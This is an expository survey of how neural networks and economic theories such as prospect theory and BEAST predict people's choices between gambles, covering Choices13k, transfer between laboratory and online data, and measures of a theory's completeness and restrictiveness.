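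Workers got 75 cents plus 10% of one randomly selected reward, with no bonus if that reward was negative, so a loss of 31 cost them no more than a loss of 1. In one Choices13k problem, gamble B loses 31 with probability 0.75 and otherwise wins about 87, which gives it a negative expected value. But when losses count as zero, B is worth about 21.8 on average towards the bonus, and gamble A is worth 9.45. Anyone who cared only about the bonus should have chosen B, but 22% of choices went to B. Most people seem to have responded to the payoffs on the screen instead of the payment rule, though the rule may still have made losses matter less than they would if workers could lose real money.

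The new data showed how much the BEAST prior was worth. Bourgin and colleagues set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on different portions of the rest. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the error was 0.016 with the prior and 0.039 without it. With 4%, the pre-trained network reached 0.0138, slightly better than a random forest trained on everything. With all the training data the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so the prior no longer made any real difference. For this kind of network, BEAST was a substitute for data. (BEAST can still be useful in other ways, since Plonsky and colleagues later reported that BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning models on large datasets.)

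### Relaxing one assumption at a time

An unconstrained network may predict well without anyone knowing why. To find out which assumptions of the older theories made predictions less accurate, Peterson and colleagues built a series of networks in 2021, each with fewer assumptions than the last.

They used 9,831 of the problems, almost certainly because they left out those with hidden probabilities and those in which the payoffs of the two gambles are correlated. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) makes these exclusions and arrives at the same total. The exclusions make sense, because expected utility and prospect theory need stated probabilities, and neither takes account of correlation.

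The first network learns a utility function, which takes a payoff as input and returns a utility. The rest of the model is ordinary expected utility with a Boltzmann rule. Training adjusts the shape of the utility curve to reduce the prediction error. An economist who tests expected utility usually has to pick a formula for the curve, and if the model fails, the formula may be at fault. The network can learn practically any smooth curve, so a poor score is evidence against expected utility itself or against the choice rule.

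The later networks follow the same logic:

| Class of model | Value of gamble A | What the step gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $\sum_i x_i p_i$ | Nothing yet |
| Learned expected utility | $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$ | No axiom, only the idea that money counts in proportion to its amount |
| Learned prospect theory | $\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$ | Independence |
| Any value for each gamble alone | $f(x_A,p_A)$ | The weighted sum |
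| Unconstrained network | No separate value; $P(A)=g(x_A,p_A,x_B,p_B)$ | Transitivity |

Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two a person prefers. Dividing both chances by four in the 3-or-4 problem mixes each gamble with a third that pays nothing, and this reversed the majority choice. Peterson and colleagues mention violations of independence only at the fourth row of the table, but curved probability weights already allow them.

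Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Of the models in the table, only the unconstrained network can violate transitivity and produce cycles like the one in Tversky's 1969 experiment. This ability doesn't mean that people in Choices13k had cyclical preferences, because the pairs were drawn at random and the data rarely include all three pairings of any three gambles. The network's extra flexibility may be capturing some other pattern.

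The learned utility function looked much like those economists had proposed: each extra dollar added less utility, and losses were treated differently from gains. After training on about a quarter of the data, it predicted choices better than all of the older utility formulas. The learned probability weights needed about a fifth of the data to predict better than the older weighting formulas. They inflated low and medium probabilities, but much less than prospect theory usually requires. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of problems. Feedback may be another reason, because people in the 2010 contest who learned from experience took a gamble with a rare high payoff much less often than people who read a description.

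### Small gaps and large gaps

Learned expected utility predicted the majority choice in 81.41% of problems, learned prospect theory in 82.33%, and the unconstrained network in 84.81%. On about 1,000 held-out problems, the network was correct on about 34 more than learned expected utility, which seems a small improvement for dropping nearly every assumption in decision theory.

The squared errors, which Peterson and colleagues plot against the amount of training data, show a different pattern. Moving from expected utility to prospect theory reduces the error least, allowing any value function reduces it more, and letting both gambles enter one network reduces it most. Other researchers' versions of this unconstrained network give a sense of the scale of the errors. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* reports a test error of 0.0133 for a retrained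 copy, and *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* reports about 0.014 for a small network with 2,273 parameters.

The two measures diverge because, on problems where most people choose the same option, a model can greatly reduce its squared error without predicting the majority choice more often. If 90% of people choose A, predictions of 60% and 85% both get the majority right, but their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.0025.

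No model could reach 100% accuracy on majority choices. If the true choice rate for an option is 55%, a sample of 16 people will show a majority for the other option more than a quarter of the time, assuming that people differ as much as they did in CPC18. Even a perfect model would be marked wrong in those cases, so 84.81% is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

Sampling error also makes relative differences in squared error look smaller. On the same assumption, it adds about $0.1125/16\approx 0.007$ to the error of every model tested on Choices13k. Bourgin and colleagues' random forest had an error of 0.0141 and their best network 0.0091, about a third less. After subtracting 0.007 from both, the network's error is about 70% lower. A difference of 0.005 can therefore matter, although this calculation is rough because online workers may vary more or less than Israeli students.

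*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that an automated search found a compact prospect-theory formula that predicts 82.4% of majority choices in Choices13k, about the same as the learned version. This suggests that little is left to gain within prospect theory's form, and that a clearly better model would probably have to drop the theory's assumptions about how values and probability weights combine.

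### Why cumulative prospect theory lost its lead

Peterson and colleagues also trained a network version of cumulative prospect theory. It did better than the simpler version of prospect theory when the training set was about as big as the largest earlier experiments. With more data, it did slightly worse.

The two versions overlap, but neither is a special case of the other. One gamble shown in the experiment pays 1 with probability 0.6, 44 with probability 0.1, 48 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.2. If the 1992 function weights each probability separately, the three large payoffs get a combined weight of about 0.63, although their combined probability is only 0.4. Cumulative weighting gives them a combined weight of about 0.37, however many payoffs share the 0.4. Cumulative weighting therefore prevents the model from preferring a dominated gamble.

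When there are few examples, such a restriction is useful even if it isn't quite true of people, because it rules out many bad models that happen to fit the noise. As the data grow, the noise averages out and the simpler version can learn weights that avoid the worst mistakes. The restriction then makes predictions worse wherever people depart from it. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Reichman and colleagues argue that it explains much of the history of the field, because psychologists have always had small datasets, on which simple theories predicted best. Peterson and colleagues don't isolate which departures from cumulative weighting made its predictions worse.

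BEAST went through a similar reversal, beating all the other models on small amounts of data but falling behind the unconstrained network as the training set grew. None of 21 other well-known theories, including several in which the value of one gamble depends on the other, outperformed prospect theory on the full dataset.

### The mixture of theories

The unconstrained network predicted best but explained little, so Peterson and colleagues looked for which parts of its flexibility accounted for its better predictions. They went back to the weighted sum and let the utility function depend on other payoffs in the problem. Predictions hardly improved when it depended only on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved markedly when it depended on the payoffs in both gambles. Letting the probability weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles improved predictions only a little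 more.

They then looked for the problems on which the older theories did worst compared with the unconstrained network, and found two main kinds. In one, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. The second set likely losses against high uncertainty. These findings led to a model called the mixture of theories, in which people use different strategies for different problems.

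The model works as follows:

1. If every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, skip the valuation. The predicted chance of choosing the worse gamble is a fixed number, learned from the data and the same for all such problems.
2. Otherwise, feed both gambles into two small networks. One decides how to mix two utility functions, and the other decides how to mix two probability-weighting functions.
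3. Use the mixed functions to value both gambles, and convert the difference into a choice probability.

In symbols, the value of gamble A is

$$V(A)=\sum_{i\in A}\Big(\sum_{j}\omega_j\,u_j(x_i)\Big)\Big(\sum_{k}\omega'_k\,\pi_k(p_i)\Big)$$

The mixing weights in each set, $\omega$ and $\omega'$, add up to 1 and can change from one problem to the next, while the two utility functions and two weighting functions stay the same. Training produced one utility function that treats gains and losses symmetrically and another with clear loss aversion. One weighting function leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other inflates low probabilities, much as in classic prospect theory.

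Suppose, for example, that the model mixes a symmetric function, which values money at its face amount, with a loss-averse one, which counts losses double. A gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 10 is worth 0 under the first function and −5 under the second. The mixed value is −1 if the alternative to the gamble leads to a weight of 0.2 on the loss-averse function, and −4 if a different alternative leads to a weight of 0.8.

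The mixture predicted 84.15% of majority choices, slightly fewer than the unconstrained network. Its squared error was as low or slightly lower, and it needed less data. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility function it used, while the smallest payoff and the number of losses best predicted which weighting function it used. A version whose mixing networks received the payoffs but not the probabilities did about equally well.

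Despite its name, the model is only partly readable. The four curves are easy to inspect, but the networks that mix them are not, and the list of best predictors only summarises what those networks do. Peterson and colleagues also added the rule for dominated gambles after studying where simpler models failed on this dataset. To check that they had not tailored the model to that data, they collected choices on 1,000 further problems from new participants, and the main findings held up. Seror (2026) reports in *A Random Rule Model* that switching between a few simple rules, depending on the problem, also comes close to the most flexible network.

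The mixture can also be fitted to one person. Peterson and colleagues started with the version trained on everyone, adjusted it to each participant's choices, and tested it on other choices by the same person. Its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula for prospect theory, fitted in the same way. This advantage of about 8% might come from a better account of the individual, or it might carry over from the better group model used as the starting point. A comparison with the plain group average, which nobody beat in the individual track of CPC18, would help to separate these explanations.

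An average can also hide differences between people. *To each their own theory* compared more than 20 theories on each of 300 individuals. The mixture explained the most, but almost every theory was the best fit for some people. Prospect theory and regret theory also did well. In regret theory, people care about how an outcome compares with what the other option would have paid.

### What context dependence means

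Peterson and colleagues conclude that risky choice depends on context, meaning that a gamble's apparent value changes with the gamble it is compared with. Context here doesn't include the person's mood, wealth or earlier choices. Their main evidence is that a network that takes in both gambles together has lower squared error than the best model that values each gamble separately.

The gap shows that giving each gamble a single value and applying a Boltzmann rule cannot fit the choices as well. This could be because a gamble's value changes from pair to pair, but it could also be because the amount of noise does. A gamble that pays 21 or 23 is obviously better than one that pays 19 or 20. In another pair, the values might also differ by 2, but finding the better gamble might take a difficult comparison of large gains and losses. With one determinism parameter for all problems, say $\beta=0.2$,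 the Boltzmann rule predicts that people will choose the better gamble 60% of the time in both pairs. If they choose it more often in the easy pair, a model that takes in both gambles will do better, even if every gamble's value is fixed.

Making the utility function depend on both gambles doesn't settle whether a person's values or their noise changes between problems. Multiplying every utility in a problem by the same factor has exactly the same effect on the Boltzmann rule as multiplying $\beta$ by that factor, so a model with changing utilities can also represent fixed values with changing noise. The distinction is important for a preference learner because, if the person's values don't shift with the menu, the learner only needs a better account of mistakes.

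Some evidence suggests that more than noise is involved. Changing $\beta$ can move a prediction closer to one half or further away, but never across it, and the unconstrained network correctly predicted the majority choice in more problems than learned prospect theory did. The mixture also learned two utility functions with different shapes, so changing the mix can change which gamble has the higher value. However, some of the improvement in predicting majority choices could come from dropping the weighted sum, which doesn't require context. Some of the noise may also come from the participants rather than the gambles, since Thomas and colleagues, in *Modelling dataset bias*, found signs that the online workers chose more randomly than people in the laboratory.

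## Whether models trained on one dataset predict another

Testing a model on held-out problems shows whether it has learned more than its training examples, but is much less informative about whether it has learned something about people in general. When researchers hold out a tenth of Choices13k, the training and test choices come from the same online workers, on the same website and for the same pay, and the same random procedure generates all the problems. Any habit peculiar to that study appears in both the training and test data, so a model scores better by reproducing it.

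A transfer test removes some of this help by changing the people, the laboratory or the format. Peterson and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind by collecting choices on 1,000 further problems from new participants. These participants came from Prolific, another website where people do paid studies, though, so the test could not reveal anything that online workers have in common.

### From the laboratory to the web and back

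Thomas and colleagues ran a fuller test in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024). They trained models on either the laboratory data from CPC15 or the online data from Choices13k, and tested each model on both. The two datasets suit this test because their problems come from the same space and the online experiment closely copied the laboratory's format, so the datasets differ much more in their people and conditions than in their gambles.

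CPC15 is too small to train a network from scratch, so the laboratory network first learned to reproduce BEAST's predictions. The table gives squared errors on held-out problems, multiplied by 100. A score of 1.00 means predictions typically miss the observed choice rate by about 10 percentage points.

| Trained on | Model | CPC15 | CPC18 | Choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC15 | BEAST | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
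| CPC15 | Random forest with psychological features | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| CPC15 | Network, pre-trained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Choices13k | Random forest with psychological features | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Choices13k | Network, pre-trained on BEAST | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Choices13k | Network, no pre-training | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

The laboratory network's error is 0.53 on new laboratory problems and 2.77 on Choices13k. Some of this increase is sampling error. Because only about 16 people answered each Choices13k problem, sampling error adds roughly 0.7 to any score on that dataset, but less than 0.1 to a score on CPC15. After these amounts are subtracted, the network's error is still four to five times as large on Choices13k. The network trained only on Choices13k has an error of 1.30 on Choices13k and 1.94 on the laboratory problems, which is about three times as large after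 the same correction.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the laboratory network scored 0.64 on the CPC18 test problems, which were new and were given to new participants. Those participants were again students at the same two Israeli universities. The network had learned something that held for such students in general but not for American online workers.

Pre-training on BEAST helped the Choices13k network predict laboratory choices, lowering its error from 1.94 to 1.38. Bourgin and colleagues had found that this pre-training made no real difference on Choices13k itself once the network had all the training data, so a theory may still help a network predict a different dataset when it no longer improves predictions on the one used for training. The comparison somewhat overstates the theory's benefit, though. BEAST's developers had fitted it to the CPC15 training problems, so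 the pre-trained network had already learned about laboratory choices indirectly.

### Why the online choices looked different

The two datasets share too few problems to compare people's answers directly, so Thomas and colleagues used the laboratory network and the network trained only on Choices13k as stand-ins for the two groups of people. They ran both networks on all the online problems, then looked for features of the problems that accounted for the differences between their predictions.

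The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variance in a linear regression. Adding simple comparisons between the gambles, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%. The difference in expected value explained about 42% on its own. The most useful features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. The larger this advantage, the further the online network's predicted choice rate for the better gamble fell below the laboratory network's, which put the online rates closer to 50-50.

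The clearest cases are those in which one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 12, 14 or 96 | 12, 90 or 96 |
| Probabilities | 5%, 5%, 90% | 10%, 5%, 85% |
| Chance of at least 14 | 95% | 90% |
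| Chance of at least 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least 96 | 90% | 85% |

People who prefer more money to less have no reason to choose a dominated gamble, whatever they think about risk. Choosing one is therefore a sign of error, whereas turning down a gamble with a higher expected value could be caution. In CPC15, people chose the dominating gamble between 84% and 100% of the time in 95% of cases. In Choices13k, where 16% of the problems have a dominating gamble, the corresponding range was 62% to 97%. Small samples widen the Choices13k range, but they don't explain why its upper end is also lower.

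Thomas and colleagues also tried SHAP, a popular method for explaining a network's output by estimating how much each input contributed to it. SHAP attributed most of the output to the raw payoffs and probabilities, which did not lead them straightforwardly to dominance. They found the pattern because economists had already defined dominance and studied violations of it.

### Guessing plus noise

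If online workers are like the students but noisier, it should be possible to turn the laboratory network's predictions into good online predictions by adding noise. Thomas and colleagues assumed two kinds. A share $g$ of the participants guess, choosing each gamble half the time. The others choose as the students would, but less consistently. If the laboratory network predicts a rate of $p$, the adjusted prediction is

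$$\hat P=\tfrac{1}{2}\,g+(1-g)\,\frac{p^{f}}{p^{f}+(1-p)^{f}}$$

A factor $f$ below 1 moves the prediction towards one half. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, this is equivalent to multiplying the determinism parameter $\beta$ by $f$. The estimates were 0.276 for $g$ and 0.624 for $f$, so about 28% of the workers guess and the rest behave as if their $\beta$ were about three-fifths of the students'.

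The adjustment cut the error on the held-out online problems from 2.77 to 1.53, close to the 1.30 of the network trained only on Choices13k. This is no longer a pure test of transfer, because Thomas and colleagues estimated the adjustment's two parameters from Choices13k. But two parameters cannot capture much information about thousands of problems, so most of the improvement probably comes from a real difference in noise. On CPC15, the same adjustment raised the error from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the extra noise is specific to the online experiment.

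Noise does not explain the whole difference, since the adjusted predictions still differed from the online network's by about 9 percentage points on a typical problem. The model also cannot predict a choice rate above 86%, because it assumes that a fixed share of people guess and split evenly, yet some online rates for dominating gambles were as high as 97%. Samples of 16 people produce some rates this high by chance, but it may also be that fewer people guess when a problem is easy, which the model does not allow for.

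The model also does not show where the noise comes from. The datasets Thomas and colleagues used contain only group averages, which would look the same whether 28% of people guessed all the time or everyone guessed 28% of the time. Choices13k's filter for careless workers would have missed most random clickers, since it caught only people who kept choosing the same side of the screen.

The stakes also differed. Students in CPC15 earned 45 shekels on average, while online workers earned far less and could not lose any of it. When both gambles could only lose money, an online worker's choice therefore had no effect on their pay, and a worker who noticed this would have had no financial reason to avoid the dominated gamble.

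Laboratory participants can also be careless, so their choices should not be treated as a standard of careful choice. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions, and one in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check. They also cite research that is much more critical of data from Mechanical Turk.

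### When inattention looks like taste

A network trained on choice rates does not model mistakes separately from preferences. If workers often fail to choose the better gamble, the network lowers its error by treating that gamble as less attractive. The same problem is easier to see in the mixture of theories, because its fixed chance of choosing a dominated gamble comes from Choices13k and would be too high for the students in CPC15.

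With the noise model, we can work out how such errors could mislead a preference learner. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ and no guessing can convert any choice rate into a difference in value between the two gambles. The table gives these differences for three laboratory rates, before and after adding the noise that Thomas and colleagues estimated.

| Rate in the laboratory | Rate online | Inferred difference, laboratory | Inferred difference, online |
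|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 76% | 2.94 | 1.17 |
| 99% | 82% | 4.60 | 1.54 |

All the inferred differences are smaller online, and the large ones shrink by a greater proportion. A lower $\beta$ would correct for the shrinkage only if it were proportional. From the second row to the third, the inferred difference grows by 56% in the laboratory but by only 32% online. A learner that did not account for guessing could infer that online workers care less about each further improvement in a gamble, and might fit a more sharply curved utility function. In this example, the values are the same in both settings, and guessing alone produces the apparent change in taste.

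### New people or new gambles

Economists have studied transfer across many more datasets. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 44 groups of participants from 14 experimental papers, one of which covered 30 countries. The participants had stated their certainty equivalents for gambles with two outcomes, meaning the sure amounts they considered exactly as good as the gambles.

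The economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with at most four parameters. The flexible models were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar gambles. Within a single group, the flexible models did slightly better. Each flexible model had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, and prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's.

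To see how well the models transfer, Andrews and colleagues built forecast intervals, which are ranges that should contain a model's error on a group nobody has studied yet. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the model to one group and measure its error on another. Repeat this for every ordered pair of groups, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.
2. Sort the errors and discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.
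3. Use the range of the remaining errors as the interval for a new group.

The interval contains 90% of the observed errors, but the guarantee for a new group is a little weaker. With a 45th group there would be 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. If the new group comes from the same kind of process as the others, any of these pairs is equally likely to be the one that matters. The researchers have seen 1,892 of them, or about 96%, and 90% of 96% is about 86%. In general, with $n$ groups, $r$ of them used for training, and an interval that runs from the $1-\tau$ quantile of the errors to the $\tau$ quantile, the probability of covering the new error is at least

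$$(2\tau-1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

The guarantee holds however choices vary within or between groups, provided the new group is not systematically different. This condition can fail if researchers run experiments mainly where they expect large effects. Andrews and colleagues also derived versions that allow for such differences, and prospect theory kept its advantage over the forest in their worst-case comparisons.

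The flexible methods transferred much less reliably, and the upper ends of their intervals were about twice as high as those of the economic models. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models could reach when fitted directly to the target group. In a 2023 version of the paper, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest, so the forest could transfer as well as prospect theory but could also fail much more badly. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

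A further test counts against the explanation that the forest overfits to the quirks of each group. Andrews and colleagues transferred models between countries in the study of 30 countries, where nearly all the groups had faced the same 28 gambles. The models' intervals for raw error were indistinguishable. If the forest had mainly been learning local quirks, it should have done worse here too.

They then rearranged the same data so that each gamble formed its own domain, with answers from all 30 countries combined. Models had to learn from one gamble and predict another, and the economic models had an even larger advantage than in the main test. This task is extreme for a forest, which can only predict an average when trained on a single gamble, but the pattern also held with three or five training gambles.

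The paper shows why with an example in which people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts 3 for every gamble. Expected utility uses the answer to set the curvature of its utility function. For a new gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, it predicts a value just under 11. The tree still predicts 3, even though the gamble pays at least 10. But if another group values the original gamble at 4, both models predict 3 and are off by 1.

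These results help explain what happened between CPC15 and Choices13k. The gambles came from the same space, and the main change was in the people and conditions. Economic structure gave no clear advantage in that kind of transfer. BEAST fits this pattern, since its error on the online data was 2.53, only a little below the network's 2.77. A theory of how people value gambles can help a model predict choices between new gambles, but not how many people in a new population are guessing. A small sample of choices from that population may be the simplest way to find out.

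### Combining theory with learning

Andrews and colleagues did not test hybrids, which feed a theory's predictions or ideas into a flexible algorithm. Plonsky and colleagues reported in November 2025 that one hybrid, the CPC18 winner BEAST-GB, predicted two large datasets better than dozens of earlier behavioural models and neural networks with plenty of training data. BEAST, the underlying theory, did not need to predict well on its own, because the decision trees can learn where it goes wrong in a particular dataset and correct for it, including any errors that come from noisier participants.

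Such a correction could fail to transfer, but BEAST-GB also generalised well to experimental contexts it was not trained on. Plonsky and colleagues report that it did better than "direct empirical generalization", which probably means using the choices observed in one context to forecast those in another. This baseline is hard to beat, because observed choices already reflect whatever makes a gamble attractive. A model might still beat it by smoothing out sampling error or adjusting for the change in context.

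The ranking of theories may also change between datasets. *Beyond analytic bounds*, which re-examines such rankings, describes a comparison of 58 published models on a large body of individual choices. A variant of cumulative prospect theory predicted best, both for gambles with only gains and for those that mixed gains and losses. But in CPC15 and CPC18, BEAST and related models predicted far better than prospect theory.

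The two results are compatible because BEAST was not among the 58 models. It has no formula for the probability of a choice and has to simulate thousands of agents, which makes it awkward to fit to one person at a time. The competitions' main contests also scored predictions of average choice rates. Simulating many different agents is well suited to predicting an average, but the variety among them may be of little use for predicting what one person will choose.

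## Measuring how complete a theory is

An error score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict. Part of BEAST's larger error on the online data, for example, arose because fewer people had answered each problem. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that 55% accuracy would be very good for predicting whether a stock will rise or fall, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

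A later version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2021), gives a numerical example. An outcome is either 0 or 1, and its chance of being 1 depends on two yes-or-no features. That chance is 0% with neither feature and 100% with both. In one case, either feature alone gives a chance of 50%. In another, one feature alone gives 10% and the other gives 90%. A model that counts the features and divides by two has an expected squared error of 0.125 in both cases. No model can do better in the first case, but in the second, a model that weights the features separately has an error of 0.045.

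Completeness takes this into account. It is the error that a theory removes, compared with a naive baseline, as a share of the error that the best possible model would remove:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

If the baseline's error is 0.10, the theory's is 0.04 and the best achievable is 0.02, the theory removes 0.06 out of a possible 0.08, so it is 75% complete. The result depends a good deal on the other two errors, even when the theory's predictions stay the same:

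| Baseline | Theory | Best achievable | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 67% |

A weak baseline makes a theory look more complete. In Choices13k, learned expected utility predicted 81.41% of majority choices and the unconstrained network predicted 84.81%. If we treat the network as the best possible model, expected utility is 90% complete compared with a coin flip. Compared with a hypothetical simple rule that predicted 80% of choices, it would be only 29% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues tried several plausible baselines in one of their applications and found that completeness stayed about the same, but a completeness percentage is still hard to interpret without its baseline.

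With squared error, completeness and the equivalent number of observations rank theories in the same order on any one dataset. Let $D$ be the amount by which the theory's error exceeds the best achievable error, and $D_0$ the same amount for the baseline. Completeness is $1-D/D_0$ and the equivalent number of observations is $S^2/D$, so both rise as $D$ falls.

The lowest achievable error also depends on whether a model predicts single choices or average choice rates. People often answer the same question differently when they see it again. For example, someone offered 20 tokens for certain or a 20% chance of 100 might take either. Averaging cancels out most of this variation, so models such as BEAST can explain more than 90% of the variance in average choice rates. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) describes this result as surprising because of people's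 inconsistency. If every choice were a coin flip, the lowest possible squared error would be 0.25 for a single choice and 0.0025 for the average of 100 independent choices.

### Estimating the ceiling

When many people have answered each problem, researchers can estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table. The table has one row per problem and predicts the average of that problem's answers in the training data. Fudenberg and colleagues split the answers at random into ten parts, filled in the table from nine of them, scored it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. Every problem appears in both the training and the test data, so the table only has to estimate averages, not generalise to new problems.

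Those averages contain sampling error. If every problem has $n$ training answers, the table's expected squared error is $1+1/n$ times the lowest achievable. For the lottery data, the table's error was 65.58 with all the answers and 65.68 with half of them, but 69.47 with a tenth, which left about 16 training answers per lottery. For the data on imaginary coin flips, the table's error with a tenth of the answers was 0.2592, worse than the baseline's 0.25 from always guessing one half. Completeness would then be meaningless, because its formula uses the table's error as the lowest achievable.

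Choices13k has only about 16 people on each problem, and many other datasets have a different problem for nearly every answer. For datasets like these, researchers estimate the ceiling on performance with a flexible model that can learn from similar problems, such as a random forest, a neural network or, more recently, a language model. But the flexible model may also miss some of the pattern, in which case the estimated ceiling is too low and the theory looks more complete than it is.

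Fudenberg and colleagues' comparison shows that the choice between the two methods can change a theory's measured completeness. On one set of games, the lookup table predicted the wrong action 41% of the time and a collection of decision trees 45% of the time. A theory that was wrong 49% of the time is 68% complete when measured against the table, but would be about 81% complete when measured against the trees. On the lotteries and the coin flips, the two methods had almost identical errors.

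### Lotteries, games and imaginary coin flips

The 2019 version reports these scores:

| Task | Theory | Baseline error | Theory's error | Table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing lotteries | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Pricing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with no dominated action | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
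| Games with a better joint outcome | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
| Games with a clear level-1 action | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | Rabin (2002) | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Imitating coin flips | Rabin and Vayanos (2010) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The lottery data came from 179 students in Zurich, who gave 8,906 certainty equivalents for 50 two-outcome lotteries, half involving gains and half losses. The baseline was expected value. Prospect theory's typical error was about 8.2 units of money, close to the lookup table's error of about 8.1. In the 2021 version, prospect theory is 92% complete, with an error of 68.43. Expected utility's 11% may be a little low, because the 2019 model as written uses a lottery's utility as its predicted price without converting it back into money, which forces the utility function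 to be nearly a straight line.

A ceiling applies only to predictions made from the features researchers recorded, here the prizes and probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues also sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, then predicted the answers of new people from each group. The table's error fell to 55.45. Against that ceiling, a prospect-theory model with a single set of parameters would be about 75% complete, although the comparison is rough because the test data differed. With separate parameters for each group, prospect theory was again about 96% complete. Its high score on the pooled data therefore means that information about the person could improve those predictions much more than a better formula for prizes and probabilities, which would add almost nothing.

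In the games, two players each pick one of three actions, and the model predicts which action a person picks the first time they play a given game. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes people differ in how far ahead they think. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to a random opponent, and players at higher levels choose the best reply to a mixture of the levels below them. The baseline is random guessing, which is wrong two-thirds of the time.

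By error alone, the model seems to do better on games in which the players could earn much more together by choosing actions that the theory doesn't predict for anyone above level 0. The lookup table also does better on those games, so the model is about equally complete on both of the first two sets. It is almost perfect on games in which the level-1 action is far better than the others against a random opponent. In all these games, the model's single best guess was simply the level-1 action, so the scores say little about whether people think further ahead than that. A completeness score also depends on which games the researchers chose, and a set with more of the easy ones would have given a higher number. (Other researchers have since computed completeness for a collection of 2,416 games.)

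In the coin-flip task, 471 online workers wrote 21,975 strings of eight imaginary flips, and the model was used to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The workers expected to be paid only if a computer could not identify their strings as written by a human. People who imitate chance tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and both theories reflect this. Rabin's theory treats the flips as draws without replacement from an urn that is occasionally refilled. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, each flip tends to be the opposite of earlier ones, with recent flips counting most.

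Rabin and Vayanos's model lowered the error by only 0.0008, but no model could have lowered it by more than about 0.006. The 14% is imprecise, because the standard error of the model's score is 0.0007. But a table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips was 59% complete, so both theories clearly miss most of a pattern that even this very simple summary of the sequence captures.

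### Restrictiveness

A theory may be nearly complete because it describes people well, or because it can bend to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these explanations by fitting the theory to artificial data. (The paper appeared in print in January 2026, though a first version dates from 2020.) For lotteries, the procedure goes like this:

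1. Decide which data are eligible. Here a certainty equivalent must lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery that dominates another must have a higher one.
2. Draw a set of average certainty equivalents at random from all the eligible sets.
3. Choose the theory's parameters to fit these made-up answers as closely as possible, and record the remaining error. Record the baseline's error too.
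4. Repeat 1,000 times, and divide the theory's average error by the baseline's.

In symbols, restrictiveness is

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\min_\theta d(f_\theta,f)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_f\big[d(f_{\text{baseline}},f)\big]}$$

where $f$ is an artificial dataset, $f_\theta$ is the theory's prediction with parameters $\theta$, and $d$ is the squared distance between them. A theory with $r=0$ can fit any eligible data exactly. If $r=1$, it fits artificial data no better than the baseline does.

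An older measure, proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten, is the share of possible datasets that a theory fits exactly. It can mislead because it ignores how closely the theory fits the rest. Suppose a dataset consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory allows only datasets in which the second number is higher than the first. Another divides the square of possible datasets into a fine chessboard and allows only those in the black squares. Both theories rule out half of all datasets, but every dataset is close to one that the chessboard theory allows. The chessboard theory's restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first theory.

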